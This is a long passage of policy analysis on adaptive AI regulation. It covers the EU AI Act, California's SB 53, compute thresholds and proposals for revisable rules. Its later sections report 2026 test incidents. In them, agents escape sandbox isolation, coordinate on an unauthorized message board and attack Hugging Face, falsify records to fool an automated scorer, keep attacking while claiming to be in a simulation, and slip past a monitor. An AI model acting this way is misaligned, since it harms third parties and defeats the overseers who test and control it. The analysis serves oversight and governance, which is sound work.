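Officials who run a sandbox can recommend a change in the law, but only legislators, or someone they have authorized, can make it. The European Union's AI Act and California's SB 53 both set out how such changes should be made. The AI Act, which entered into force on 1 August 2024, covers most kinds of AI, from hiring software to frontier models. SB 53 covers only frontier models and catastrophic risks. Governor Newsom signed it in September 2025, three months after the California report called for thresholds that can change.

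The AI Act's largest revision came before it was law. The first draft, of April 2021, sorted AI systems by purpose and set strict duties for sensitive uses such as medical diagnosis. ChatGPT, released in November 2022, did not fit these categories, because a single model could discuss a diagnosis, write a poem and produce software. So legislators added a separate chapter on general-purpose models. If they had passed the law two years earlier, they would have had to amend it, because a power to adjust numbers or lists would not have been enough to add that chapter.

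### A presumption at 10²⁵ operations

The added chapter puts extra duties on developers of models with "systemic risk", who must evaluate these models, test them by trying to make them misbehave, and report serious incidents. A model belongs to this class if it has "high-impact capabilities", and the Act presumes that it does if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) cites an estimate that such training cost tens of millions of euros in 2024.

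A model that exceeds the threshold is only presumed to present systemic risk. Its developer must notify the Commission, the EU's executive, within two weeks, but may argue that the model does not present such risk. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel of independent experts. The article on this procedure, reproduced by the law firm Hannes Snellman, also lets the Commission update the criteria for designation.

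Officials can therefore correct for an outdated threshold one model at a time. But they have to know about the model, and a developer that trains one with fewer than 10²⁵ operations has less reason to tell them.

### Who can change the AI Act

*Article 51* of the Act requires the European Commission to change the number "when necessary" for it to reflect the state of the art. The Commission does this by delegated act, a rule that the legislators have empowered it to make. The AI Office, which is part of the Commission, monitors technical developments that might justify a change. The Act sets no date for reconsidering the number and does not specify what finding would make a change necessary.

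The Commission consults experts before it adopts a delegated act. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, then have three months to object, and either can extend this period by another three months. The Commission's power to adopt these acts runs for five years from August 2024 and renews automatically unless Parliament or the Council opposes the renewal. Either can also revoke the power at any time.

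Other parts of the law have review dates, set out in the European Commission's *Article 112*. The last column of this table lists what legislators changed in July 2026, when they amended the Act for the first time:

| Part of the AI Act | Scheduled review | Who can change it | Change in July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold | None of its own | Commission, unless Parliament or Council objects | None |
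| List of high-risk uses | Every year | Commission, unless Parliament or Council objects | None, but the duties start later |
| Banned practices | Every year | Parliament and Council | New ban on systems that make sexual images of people without consent, or of children |
| System of supervision | By August 2028, then every four years | Parliament and Council | More powers for the AI Office |
| The whole Act | By August 2029, then every four years | Parliament and Council | Many smaller amendments |

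The compute threshold is likely to go out of date faster than anything else in the table, yet it could go five years without a scheduled review. The Commission also has the main role at every stage. It monitors, writes the reviews, adopts delegated acts, and is the only body that can propose a new law. A board of national representatives can recommend amendments, and the scientific panel can send alerts about particular models, but neither can start a revision. By contrast, the working programmes of planned adaptation kept assessment and decision separate.

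The code of practice for general-purpose models is the easiest part to revise, because changing it requires no legislation. DLA Piper's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) describes the code as a set of measures that developers can take to comply with duties that began in August 2025. The Commission and the board must regularly check whether the code is achieving its objectives, and the Commission must publish its view of whether the code is adequate. But following the code is voluntary, so a company that dislikes a stricter version can try to show that it meets its duties in some other way.

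### The Digital Omnibus

The amendments in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, are the best evidence so far of what makes the EU change its AI rules. The Commission proposed them in November 2025, and they entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the main duties for high-risk systems were due to begin.

Its most important effect was to postpone those duties. Developers of AI for sensitive uses such as hiring now have until 2 December 2027 to comply, 16 months longer than before. Those whose AI is a safety component of a regulated product have until August 2028, a year longer than before. The regulation's preamble attributes the postponement to late technical standards and the late appointment of national authorities, which together threatened to make compliance too expensive. The European Commission said it made the proposal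 in response to "implementation challenges" that companies and others had raised in consultations during 2025.

Missing standards are a serious reason for delay. A standard might set out how the maker of a hiring tool should test it for accuracy, and without one each company has to guess what a regulator will accept. But the preamble contains no claim that high-risk systems had turned out to be safer than legislators thought, and nobody could have learned whether the duties reduce harm, because they had never applied. Similarly, the authority on the invented perch lake might sensibly postpone a new catch limit because the scales had not arrived, but it would not be acting on anything it had learned about the fish.

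The preamble also says that the amendments do not reduce the level of protection. This is hard to reconcile with a transitional rule in the Act, which exempts a system already on the market when the duties begin until its maker significantly changes the design. The exemption covers every unit of the same type and model, although developers and users of systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030. If a company sells its first copy of a hiring tool in November 2027, it can keep selling that tool to private employers for years without meeting the requirements. Under the original start date, the tool would have had to comply from its first sale, so the delay permanently exempts some systems that the law would have covered.

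Legislators also relaxed companies' duty to make sure their staff understand AI, citing the burden on smaller firms. Companies must now take measures to support their staff's knowledge of AI, but do not have to guarantee a particular level.

The new ban is different because it responds to evidence of harm. The preamble cites the widespread use of "nudification" apps, which turn ordinary photographs into realistic nude images, and describes lasting psychological damage to victims. It also mentions the Act's yearly review of banned practices, though it does not attribute the ban to any particular review. The ban took effect on 2 December 2026. The law adapted roughly as legislators intended, but only once the harm was common and obvious. Legislators could not safely wait that long to act on a danger such as an engineered epidemic.

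A less noticed change improves monitoring by letting the AI Office inspect companies' premises, order them to give it access to their AI systems, and appoint independent experts to help. A company may now have to pay up to 5 per cent of its average daily turnover for each day it resists. These powers cover AI systems built on a general-purpose model when the same corporate group developed both, as well as AI in the largest online platforms.

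The Omnibus took about eight months from proposal to publication, so the EU can revise its AI law fairly quickly when companies and national governments want it to. The EU's reasons for the changes were mostly cost and missing standards. It has not yet shown whether it would move as quickly to tighten a rule that companies want left as it is.

The delay also weakens the scheduled reviews. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* puts the last main milestone at 2 August 2028, which is also the deadline for the first report on how well supervision works. That report can draw on at most eight months of experience with the rules for sensitive uses, and none with the rules for AI in regulated products.

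### SB 53 and its yearly recommendations

SB 53 defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting any later fine-tuning. A developer of such a model counts as large if it and its affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and review it every year. They must publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days of making it. California's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for each violation, including a failure to follow the published framework. A policy like Anthropic's therefore has some legal force in California, although the company can still rewrite it.

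The revenue test spares small firms the heavier duties, but a firm's revenue doesn't show how dangerous its models are. A start-up with billions of dollars from investors and almost no revenue could train one of the world's most capable models and have only the lighter duties.

The state's Department of Technology has to assess recent evidence every year and recommend whether to update these definitions. It must consider whether developers can tell before training a model if the law will cover them, and whether outsiders can verify this. The Legislature then decides. The department's first recommendations are due by 1 January 2027, so by late 2026 nobody had tested the procedure.

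Revision will probably be slow. A Californian bill introduced in early 2027 would normally reach the governor in the autumn and take effect on 1 January 2028, a year after the recommendation that prompted it. Legislators can make an urgent bill take effect immediately, but only with a two-thirds majority.

SB 53 also creates a source of evidence. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them, or tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Members of the public can report incidents too. From 2027 the office will publish a yearly summary of these reports without naming companies. Large developers must also regularly send the office summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use only internally.

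The definition of an incident leaves out many near misses. The theft of a model, or a loss of control over one, counts only if it results in death or injury. A model's deception of its developer can count even if nobody is injured, but only if it happens outside a test designed to elicit such behaviour and materially increases catastrophic risk. The eleven-month gap in Anthropic's filters would probably not have qualified, although a regulator could learn from such a failure before anyone is hurt.

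The California report recommended that the responsible agency revise the list of reportable harms as incident reports came in. Under SB 53, only the Legislature can revise the list, and the department's yearly recommendations need not cover it. The department may use the incident reports as evidence, but the law does not require it to.

### How a fixed compute number drifts

Both laws use training compute as a stand-in for what a model can do, but better algorithms keep reducing the compute needed for a given ability. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimated that the compute needed had halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. Anthropic's July 2026 policy gives a similar rate, a tripling of efficiency each year, as its example of normal progress.

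At that rate, the number of operations needed for a fixed level of ability after *t* years is:

operations needed = original number ÷ 3^t

By December 2026 the AI Act had been in force for 28 months. If the compute needed to reach a given capability falls threefold each year, it would have fallen by a factor of about 13 in that time. A developer could then use about 8 × 10²³ operations to train a model as capable as one that took 10²⁵ in August 2024. The Act would not presume that the new model had systemic risk, even though the threshold was meant to catch models that capable.

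The obvious remedy is to lower the threshold, but there is also a case for raising it. The Commission has said that the number should single out the most advanced models, and developers keep spending more on training. In Anthropic's example, the computing power available for training also triples each year. The two aims then require very different thresholds:

| Date | Threshold that catches the same ability | Threshold that catches only the largest training runs |
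|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | 10²⁵ | 10²⁵ |
| August 2025 | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 3 × 10²⁵ |
| August 2026 | 1.1 × 10²⁴ | 9 × 10²⁵ |
| August 2027 | 3.7 × 10²³ | 2.7 × 10²⁶ |

After three years the two thresholds differ by a factor of 729. A regulator worried about biological weapons would want the lower one, because an ability that helps a novice make a weapon is just as dangerous once better models exist. That threshold would cover more developers every year, including small ones. A regulator worried about unknown dangers at the frontier would want the higher one. The AI Act's phrase "state of the art" suggests the higher threshold, while "high-impact capabilities" could support either. SB 53 directs the Department of Technology to keep its definition focused on models at the frontier.

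These figures are rough, since efficiency improves faster for some abilities than for others. They also cover only training, so they leave out the gains from letting a model reason for longer before answering. If the pace of progress doubled in the way Anthropic's policy describes, efficiency would improve ninefold each year, and a threshold would be off by a factor of ten in less than 13 months. California's procedure could take almost that long to adopt a single recommendation.

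### Writing the response into the law

In *Adaptive AI Laws*, the law professor Skladany proposes that legislators decide now what will happen if AI reaches certain levels of ability or has certain effects. A law could contain a trigger that bans a type of training data once models reach a stated benchmark, or a sliding scale that gradually restricts who may use biological research models as they improve. It could also prescribe different responses to different evidence, such as restricting children's access to AI if it harmed their education and funding more access if it helped them learn.

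Skladany sees this as a public version of the if-then commitments that AI companies have made voluntarily. Those commitments do not bind every company, carry no penalties, and leave each company to decide what is safe enough. A law could fix all three problems, and legislators could pass it before they agree on how fast AI will advance, since most of its provisions would take effect only when their conditions were met.

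The conditions are hard to write. Skladany does not specify a benchmark or a score, and models can outgrow a test, as Anthropic's models did. A law tied to such a test would be triggered once and then be useless. Someone would have to keep replacing the test, and that person would have much of the power that the law was supposed to settle in advance.

Mehta (2026), in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, borrows from banking to avoid relying on a single fixed level. After the 2008 financial crisis, regulators began requiring banks to hold extra capital when lending across the economy grew unusually fast. Mehta would similarly require stronger safeguards when AI capabilities advance unusually fast across the industry. The scheme covers models that companies use internally, which tend to be their most capable and are largely outside existing regulation.

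One of its measures estimates how much damage a model could do if it did not behave as intended:

effective compute at risk = effective training compute × autonomy × reach

Autonomy and reach are scores between 0 and 1, relative to the most autonomous and most widely connected models in the industry. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company trains a model with 5 × 10²⁶ effective operations and gives it an autonomy score of 0.8 and a reach of 0.1. The product is 4 × 10²⁵. If the company then connects the model to many more of its systems, raising its reach to 0.5, the product becomes five times as high without any further training. A threshold based only on training compute would not reflect this increase.

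A public index would track how fast the total is rising at the most important companies, along with scores on standard tests and any dangerous capabilities that evaluators find. When the index rose quickly, companies would have to do more testing, isolate their models from networks or deploy them more slowly. When progress slowed, the requirements would relax. Mehta would measure change over weeks or a few quarters, not over years as banking regulators do. A model that crossed a dangerous threshold could set off stricter controls immediately.

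Because the index scores models relative to one another, their scores would not change if every company's models became twice as autonomous in the same year, even though all of them would be more dangerous. The standard tests in the index might catch this. Another weakness is that the official in charge would have to respond publicly to the index but could still decide not to tighten the rules. At Glen Canyon Dam, officials with the same freedom kept finding reasons not to act. Mehta proposes starting with a voluntary pilot because no American agency currently has the authority to require AI companies nationwide to report incidents.

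### Speed limits and the White House Accord

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has asked Congress for a law that would directly regulate the pace of AI development. His November 2026 outline has five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, outside evaluators working inside companies, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing the frontier. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that companies would have to assess the risks each time they began training a new frontier model or using one internally.

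The speed limit would be a waiting period during which a company could not use a new frontier model to make later ones more capable. Amodei recommended 60 to 90 days, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving* (2026), but Anthropic has adopted only 14 days and says it may lengthen that period.

Suppose a company takes 120 days to develop each model and immediately uses it to help develop the next. If work on the next model had to wait until the new one could be used, a 14-day pause would lengthen the cycle by 12 per cent, a 60-day pause by 50 per cent and a 90-day pause by 75 per cent. The real delay would be smaller because researchers could keep working with the previous model during the pause.

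A waiting period is easier to define than a capability threshold. Inspectors would only have to determine whether a model was new enough to be covered and whether anyone had used it for forbidden research, rather than how dangerous it was. They would need access to the company's internal records to check this, so the waiting period depends on Amodei's proposal for evaluators inside companies.

Congress had not passed such a law by early December 2026. The nearest federal equivalent is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which companies signed with President Trump on 29 September. Amodei says it calls for similar steps on outside evaluators, but it is voluntary, so it does not create the legal duties he wants.

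### Delegation and legal certainty

Any law that can change without a new vote gives power to people who were not elected to make laws. EU treaties limit this power by allowing the Commission to alter only "non-essential elements" of a law by delegated act. The Commission can change the compute threshold this way, although doing so could bring dozens of companies under the rules or release them. California has avoided the problem by letting its Department of Technology only recommend changes, but this makes its law slower to revise.

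An automatic trigger transfers some of the official's discretion to whoever maintains the measure. If a law imposes duties on every model that passes a private organization's test, the organization can narrow the law's reach by making the test harder. Companies that pay for the test or help design it gain some of that power.

The other objection is about legal certainty. Companies plan training runs months ahead and need to know which rules will apply. Skladany argues that pre-written triggers help because companies can see in advance what the law will require at each stage. They can, but a company can't be sure what its model will be able to do, and therefore which requirements will apply, until it has trained the model. Compute is much more predictable, so legislators have a good reason to keep using it despite its drift. They could use it to decide which models need testing and base the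 safeguards on the test results.

Ordinary legislation is not always more predictable. European companies that had prepared for the high-risk rules of August 2026 learned only in July that the start date had officially moved, while those that had gambled on a delay avoided the expense of preparing. A published formula for adjusting the compute threshold every January, with a limit on how far it could move in one year, would have given companies more warning. The tuna commission sets its quotas this way, so fleets know their catch limits three years at a time.

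## Where the comparison with ecosystems holds for frontier AI and where it fails

Even when a law provides for its own revision, officials must learn what to revise. They can learn this through adaptive management only if decisions recur, monitoring can reduce the uncertainty, managers control what they are testing and can reverse their mistakes, and feedback arrives in time. Frontier AI meets some of these conditions better than any fishery does, and others worse.

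### The case for rules that evolve with AI

Reuel and Undheim (2024), in *Generative AI Needs Adaptive Governance*, make the broadest case for borrowing from environmental policy. Lawmakers often write a law and leave it unchanged for five or ten years, which can work in a mature industry. Expert knowledge about generative AI can go out of date within months, so Reuel and Undheim argue for adaptive governance, in which regulation and technology evolve together. This is looser than adaptive management because it requires flexible institutions and many participants but not rival predictions.

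Under Reuel and Undheim's plan, government committees would regularly consult outside experts and recommend changes, which would take effect through a shortened legal procedure. Companies would have to report AI incidents to a central register. About 3 per cent of investment in AI would go to governance and safety. Reuel and Undheim accept that fast revision could lead to weak oversight, shallow analysis, regulatory capture and uncertainty for businesses. Their remedies include outside review boards and set periods for deeper study.

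Reuel and Undheim are more confident in the environmental model than its record justifies, since most attempts at adaptive management never reached the stage of running an experiment. They would also share monitoring and revision among governments, companies, academics, campaign groups and citizens, with government as a convenor and not "the ultimate judge". Interested parties at Glen Canyon Dam share the work in a similar way, and they have often blocked one another. Reuel and Undheim also wrongly say that the AI Act has no provision for updating its compute threshold, which the European Commission can change.

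*Adaptive Regulation of Emerging Technologies, Risks and Reactions* (2026), a paper from George Washington University, recommends adaptive regulation as the default for new technologies because officials start with little information and the technology keeps changing. But it treats extreme risks separately, along with "reactive" risks, where people respond to a rule by getting round it or turning against it.

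### Decisions that recur

Duck managers make one main decision a year. A frontier developer may release several models in that time, and it decides separately how to train, test and deploy each one. A regulator therefore has plenty of chances to apply what it learns.

Each decision about frontier AI concerns a different model, and a lesson about one model may not hold for its successor, whereas a mallard in 2026 is much like a mallard in 1995. Regulators could learn more reliably about things that stay the same between models, such as whether a company's alarms work and how quickly its staff respond. Some decisions also happen only once for each model, so a company that publishes a model's weights can't try a different policy for that model the following year.

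### Uncertainty that tests can reduce

AI researchers can run experiments that would be impossible in a fishery. They can copy a model, return it to an earlier point in a task, change one detail and see whether it behaves differently. Anthropic did this in 2026 after its models had broken into real organizations' computers during cybersecurity tests. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation, despite considerable evidence that it was on the real internet. When the researchers added clearer signs that the setting was real, the model became more likely to acknowledge possible harm but kept attacking. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

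Anthropic then simulated the incident and tested several models on it, a more controlled comparison than managers of the Fraser River salmon ever had. Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, compared with roughly 30 per cent for two newer models.

But the newer models took harmful actions only after stating, correctly, that the setting was simulated, so the 30 per cent figure may not predict what they would do in a real one. Anthropic's pre-release tests had also given no warning of such serious misbehaviour. The company had never tried a cybersecurity exercise that had no permitted solution and contained conflicting signs about whether it was real.

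Researchers can only test for dangers that someone has thought of. In The Regulatory Review's *How to Regulate, or Not Regulate, AI* (2026), Viktor Mayer-Schönberger and Urs Gasser recall that authorities in the early days of steam trains feared passengers would run out of oxygen above 20 miles an hour, but neglected the much greater danger of exploding boilers. A monitoring programme designed around those fears would have spent years collecting data on passengers' breathing rather than on boilers.

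### Tests that did not stay contained

Adaptive managers are supposed to choose experiments that cannot endanger the whole stock. The equivalent in AI is a test environment that isolates a model from the outside world, and several of these environments failed in 2026.

In July, OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack software. To see what they were capable of, it gave them fewer safeguards than its products have. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models got around the controls isolating them from the internet, then broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

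METR, working with a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, found that about 1,200 agents had communicated through an unauthorized message board, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Many had tasks that were impossible to complete as intended, and they were mainly looking for information about how the test was scored.

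Anthropic's four incidents had a more ordinary cause. A contractor's test environment was mistakenly connected to the internet, although the models had been told it was not. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a separate case in which the UK's AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access for a test, and the model took unauthorized actions online. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Claude also submitted real forms on websites and worked around the sites' restrictions, after which Anthropic cut off live web access for its internal evaluations.

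Anthropic believes its four incidents would not have happened if the environments had been isolated as planned. That is a good reason to improve the engineering, but it doesn't apply to OpenAI's case, where agents got through a tested barrier by finding flaws that nobody knew about.

These tests can be riskier than ordinary use because evaluators remove safeguards to find the limit of a model's ability. OpenAI later found that giving a model the instructions and software used in ChatGPT could make it more than 100 times less likely to attack computer infrastructure during the same kind of test. A fisheries manager who wanted to test a fish stock this aggressively would be expected to use a small, closed lake, and AI developers thought their own tests were similarly contained.

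### Control over the action

Frontier developers work in several countries under different laws, and no single regulator can set rules for all of them. Adaptive management could still work across borders. Several countries' fleets catch southern bluefin tuna, and their governments now keep to a common quota. Inspectors of frontier AI would also have far fewer firms to watch than a fisheries commission has boats, because few companies can afford to train a frontier model.

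The tuna agreement took decades, though, and its members all needed the tuna stock to last. AI developers and their governments may each hope to gain by moving ahead of the others.

Downloadable weights are a harder problem because anyone with suitable computers can copy a published model, remove its safeguards and run it. The closest parallel is the smallmouth bass below Glen Canyon Dam, which managers tried to keep from breeding because they doubted they could control the fish once it became established. OpenAI expects other developers' models, including open-source ones, to soon have abilities comparable to those of the models in its July tests. Regulators may therefore be able to control a dangerous ability only while a few companies have it.

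### Mistakes that can be undone

A company can withdraw a model from its own servers far faster than a fish stock can recover. After the July incident, OpenAI locked away the model mainly responsible and paused part of the training of its latest models. Mayer-Schönberger and Gasser similarly argue that governments have more than one chance to regulate AI, because legislators can change a rule that turns out badly.

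Correcting the rule does not always repair the harm, however, and economists disagree about how this should affect the speed of adoption. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2023) models a society that learns about a technology's risks over time, and concludes that it should adopt the technology slowly at first and faster later. *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024) replies that some harms appear only in real use, so waiting may reveal nothing about them.

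In Gans's model, a planner chooses how widely to adopt AI in each of two periods. AI brings a benefit but may also do damage that outweighs it, and at first the planner knows only how likely that is. If AI is harmful, the chance of finding out in the first period equals the rate of adoption, so the planner learns nothing without some adoption and is sure to learn the answer only with full adoption.

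If the planner can withdraw AI after the first period, full adoption at the start is worth:

b − μd + δ(1 − μ)b

Here *b* is the benefit per period, *d* is the damage per period if AI is harmful, *μ* is the probability that it is harmful, and *δ* is the weight the planner gives to the second period. The last term is the value of learning. If no harm has appeared, the planner collects the benefit again, and otherwise withdraws AI and loses nothing more.

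Suppose, with invented numbers, that the benefit is 1, the damage is 4, the probability of harm is 30 per cent and both periods count equally. The planner expects to lose 0.2 in the first period, since 1 − (0.3 × 4) = −0.2. The second period adds an expected 0.7, so adoption is worthwhile overall. A planner who can learn and withdraw would adopt AI at a probability of harm of up to 40 per cent, compared with 25 per cent for one who cannot learn.

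The answer changes if AI can't be withdrawn, or if a laboratory could have found the harm:

| Choice in the first period | Expected value if AI can be withdrawn | Expected value if it cannot |
|---|---|---|
| Adopt fully | +0.5 | −0.4 |
| Wait for a laboratory that always detects the harm | +0.7 | +0.7 |
| Never adopt | 0 | 0 |

Gans's case for speed therefore depends on the assumption that only real use reveals harm. With these numbers, waiting would be the better choice in the first column if laboratory testing had at least a 78 per cent chance of detecting the harm. Gans finds that when adoption is irreversible, an optimistic planner should start more cautiously. A moderately pessimistic one may still adopt AI on a small scale to learn.

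The assumption is plausible for harms that depend on how people behave. Gans's example is education, where AI could make student work harder to assess and so demotivate students, but could also offer new ways to learn. The balance would be hard to predict in a laboratory. AEI (2024), a paper from the American Enterprise Institute, similarly argues that some harm is inevitable while society learns and that governments should plan how to redress it.

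Gans largely sets catastrophic risk aside and concentrates on harms such as lost jobs, misinformation and cyberattacks. In the model, the planner can always use in the second period what the first one revealed. After an engineered epidemic, the planner might not have that chance, and nobody could compensate the victims adequately. The model also assumes that delay is the only downside of laboratory tests, which the 2026 incidents show is too optimistic.

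### Feedback in time

Computers can record what an AI agent does as it happens, whereas salmon managers on the Fraser wait four years for a count. OpenAI calculated that its current monitoring system would have alerted security staff more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face, but no such system was running on those tests.

The people in charge learned of the incidents much later than they could have from the records. In late May an OpenAI team saw agents using a message board and reaching the internet, but the leaders who dealt with a related security problem in early July did not know about the message board. Agents set up a new one on 8 July and broke into Hugging Face on 11 July. OpenAI's alarm went off on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face publicly disclosed the intrusion. Anthropic discovered in August that one of its four incidents had happened in January.

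To prevent a repeat of the July attack, a company would need to decide on a response and carry it out in less than three days. When one of its most severe alerts goes off, OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity behind it unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This is a good trigger because pausing is the default.

Legislation works on a slower timescale. *The Future-Proof Fantasy of AI Regulation* describes the AI Act's yearly and four-yearly reviews as "glacial". Even a monthly review would be useless in an emergency that lasts three days, so before any emergency, the law would have to require the alarms and the authority to stop a test. Regulators could then use the slower reviews to check how well these had worked.

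### When the model responds to the test

AI companies, like fishing fleets but unlike fish, can change their behaviour when a regulator changes its rules. Reuel and Undheim expect developers to divide a model into several products that each stay close to a compute threshold. A company could also avoid running a test if the result might oblige it to act.

An AI model can also respond to being measured. During OpenAI's tests, agents studied the scoring system and looked for ways to make cheating appear legitimate. Wijk and colleagues found deliberately falsified entries, all small-scale, in about 7 per cent of the records they evaluated. Greenblatt (2026), in a summary of the full report, adds that the agents seldom seemed motivated to deceive people and were mostly trying to fool an automated scorer.

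Regulators will increasingly depend on automated checks. Anthropic found that one of its new monitoring systems would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's written reasoning led it to classify the environment as simulated.

Pilots can count ducks without needing cooperation from the hunters or the birds, but a model takes part in every test of its own behaviour. Researchers can also examine a model's internal workings, which is closer to an independent count. When Anthropic did this with Mythos 5, it found only weak evidence that the model's statements did not match its internal state.

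For reactive risks, *Adaptive Regulation of Emerging Technologies, Risks and Reactions* recommends that regulators plan to cope with harm as well as prevent it. With AI, regulators might strengthen hospitals' computer security against attacks by models that no rule yet covers.

### Who holds the records

Most of the evidence about frontier models belongs to their developers. OpenAI chose which dates METR could investigate, and almost all the records METR reviewed came from a single week. Greenblatt notes that the agreement also excluded whether OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how far the intrusion had spread and how well the company had investigated it. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report, although METR stated that the company had removed nothing important to METR's conclusions except in the cases it described.

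METR also depends on the companies' goodwill. Wijk and colleagues write that they knew their report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in again, and that this affected some of their decisions as they drafted and edited it. They stand by their findings. METR deserves credit for disclosing this pressure, but a government inspector with a legal right of entry would have less reason to feel it.

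Investigators can search companies' records again for incidents they missed, an advantage over fishing logbooks, since nobody can recount the tuna of 1994. Anthropic missed its January incident in a first search of about 141,000 test records, found it while gathering material for METR, and then widened the search to about 481 million records in all. Searching again works only if the company has kept complete records, and Anthropic's contractor platforms had not logged blocked requests for eleven months.

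Access is improving. Anthropic has agreed to let METR see records from outside the period of the incidents and talk to staff, who may share confidential information. Abdullahi (2026), in *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access*, describes a further step in October. But Anthropic chose to grant this access, and another developer could refuse.

Occasionally the evidence comes from outside the developer. Hugging Face detected and disclosed the July intrusion before OpenAI had connected the attack to its own agents, much as catches that boats had not reported were discovered at Japanese fish markets. But victims can supply such evidence only after they have been harmed.

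### When the feedback would be a catastrophe

The most serious objection to adaptive management of frontier AI is that regulators can learn from a disaster only after it has happened. Kolt (2024) argues that policymakers are responsible for anticipating catastrophic "black swans", rare events with extreme consequences, and cites COVID-19 as a warning of the harm that can follow from overlooking them. A regulator who waited for an AI-designed epidemic before tightening the rules would be running the experiment that Walters ruled out for fish stocks.

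Supporters of the adaptive approach can answer that regulators need not wait for a disaster. Aviation investigators learn from incidents in which nobody dies, and AI has begun to produce similar evidence. On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack. Nine days later, after reviewing its own tests, Anthropic published *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) and urged other developers to review theirs. Both companies then changed their monitoring and training.

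People learn the right lesson from a near miss only if someone investigates it properly. In July, Anthropic described its incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models had apparently believed they were in a simulation. By September it had concluded that the models interpreted the evidence in a biased way and behaved recklessly. If Anthropic had stopped at the first explanation, it might have repaired the test environment and left the models' behaviour alone. METR wants companies to log such incidents systematically and investigate the worst in depth, ideally using independent researchers, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

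Near misses also have to come before a catastrophe. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one serious failure in 100 becomes a catastrophe and the rest are near misses. The first ten failures then have a 90 per cent chance of all being near misses, which would give investigators ten opportunities to learn. If one failure in three becomes a catastrophe, that chance falls to less than 2 per cent. The proportion of failures that become catastrophes is likely to rise as models become more capable, because a similar failure could then do much more damage.

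For this reason it makes sense to handle extreme risks separately, as the George Washington University paper proposes. Under its proposal, regulators would first specify the extreme outcome and then use scenarios to examine it before any sign of it appears. They could then require protection against that outcome from the start and reserve trial and adjustment for harms that society can absorb.

Winter and Bullock argue in *Radical Optionality* that governments unsure about transformative AI should keep as many options open as they can. By that standard, delaying the publication of a powerful model's weights for six months is a smaller commitment than publishing them, because a company can end the delay at any time but can't recall published weights. The delay still has drawbacks, mainly for the researchers and small firms that rely on open models.
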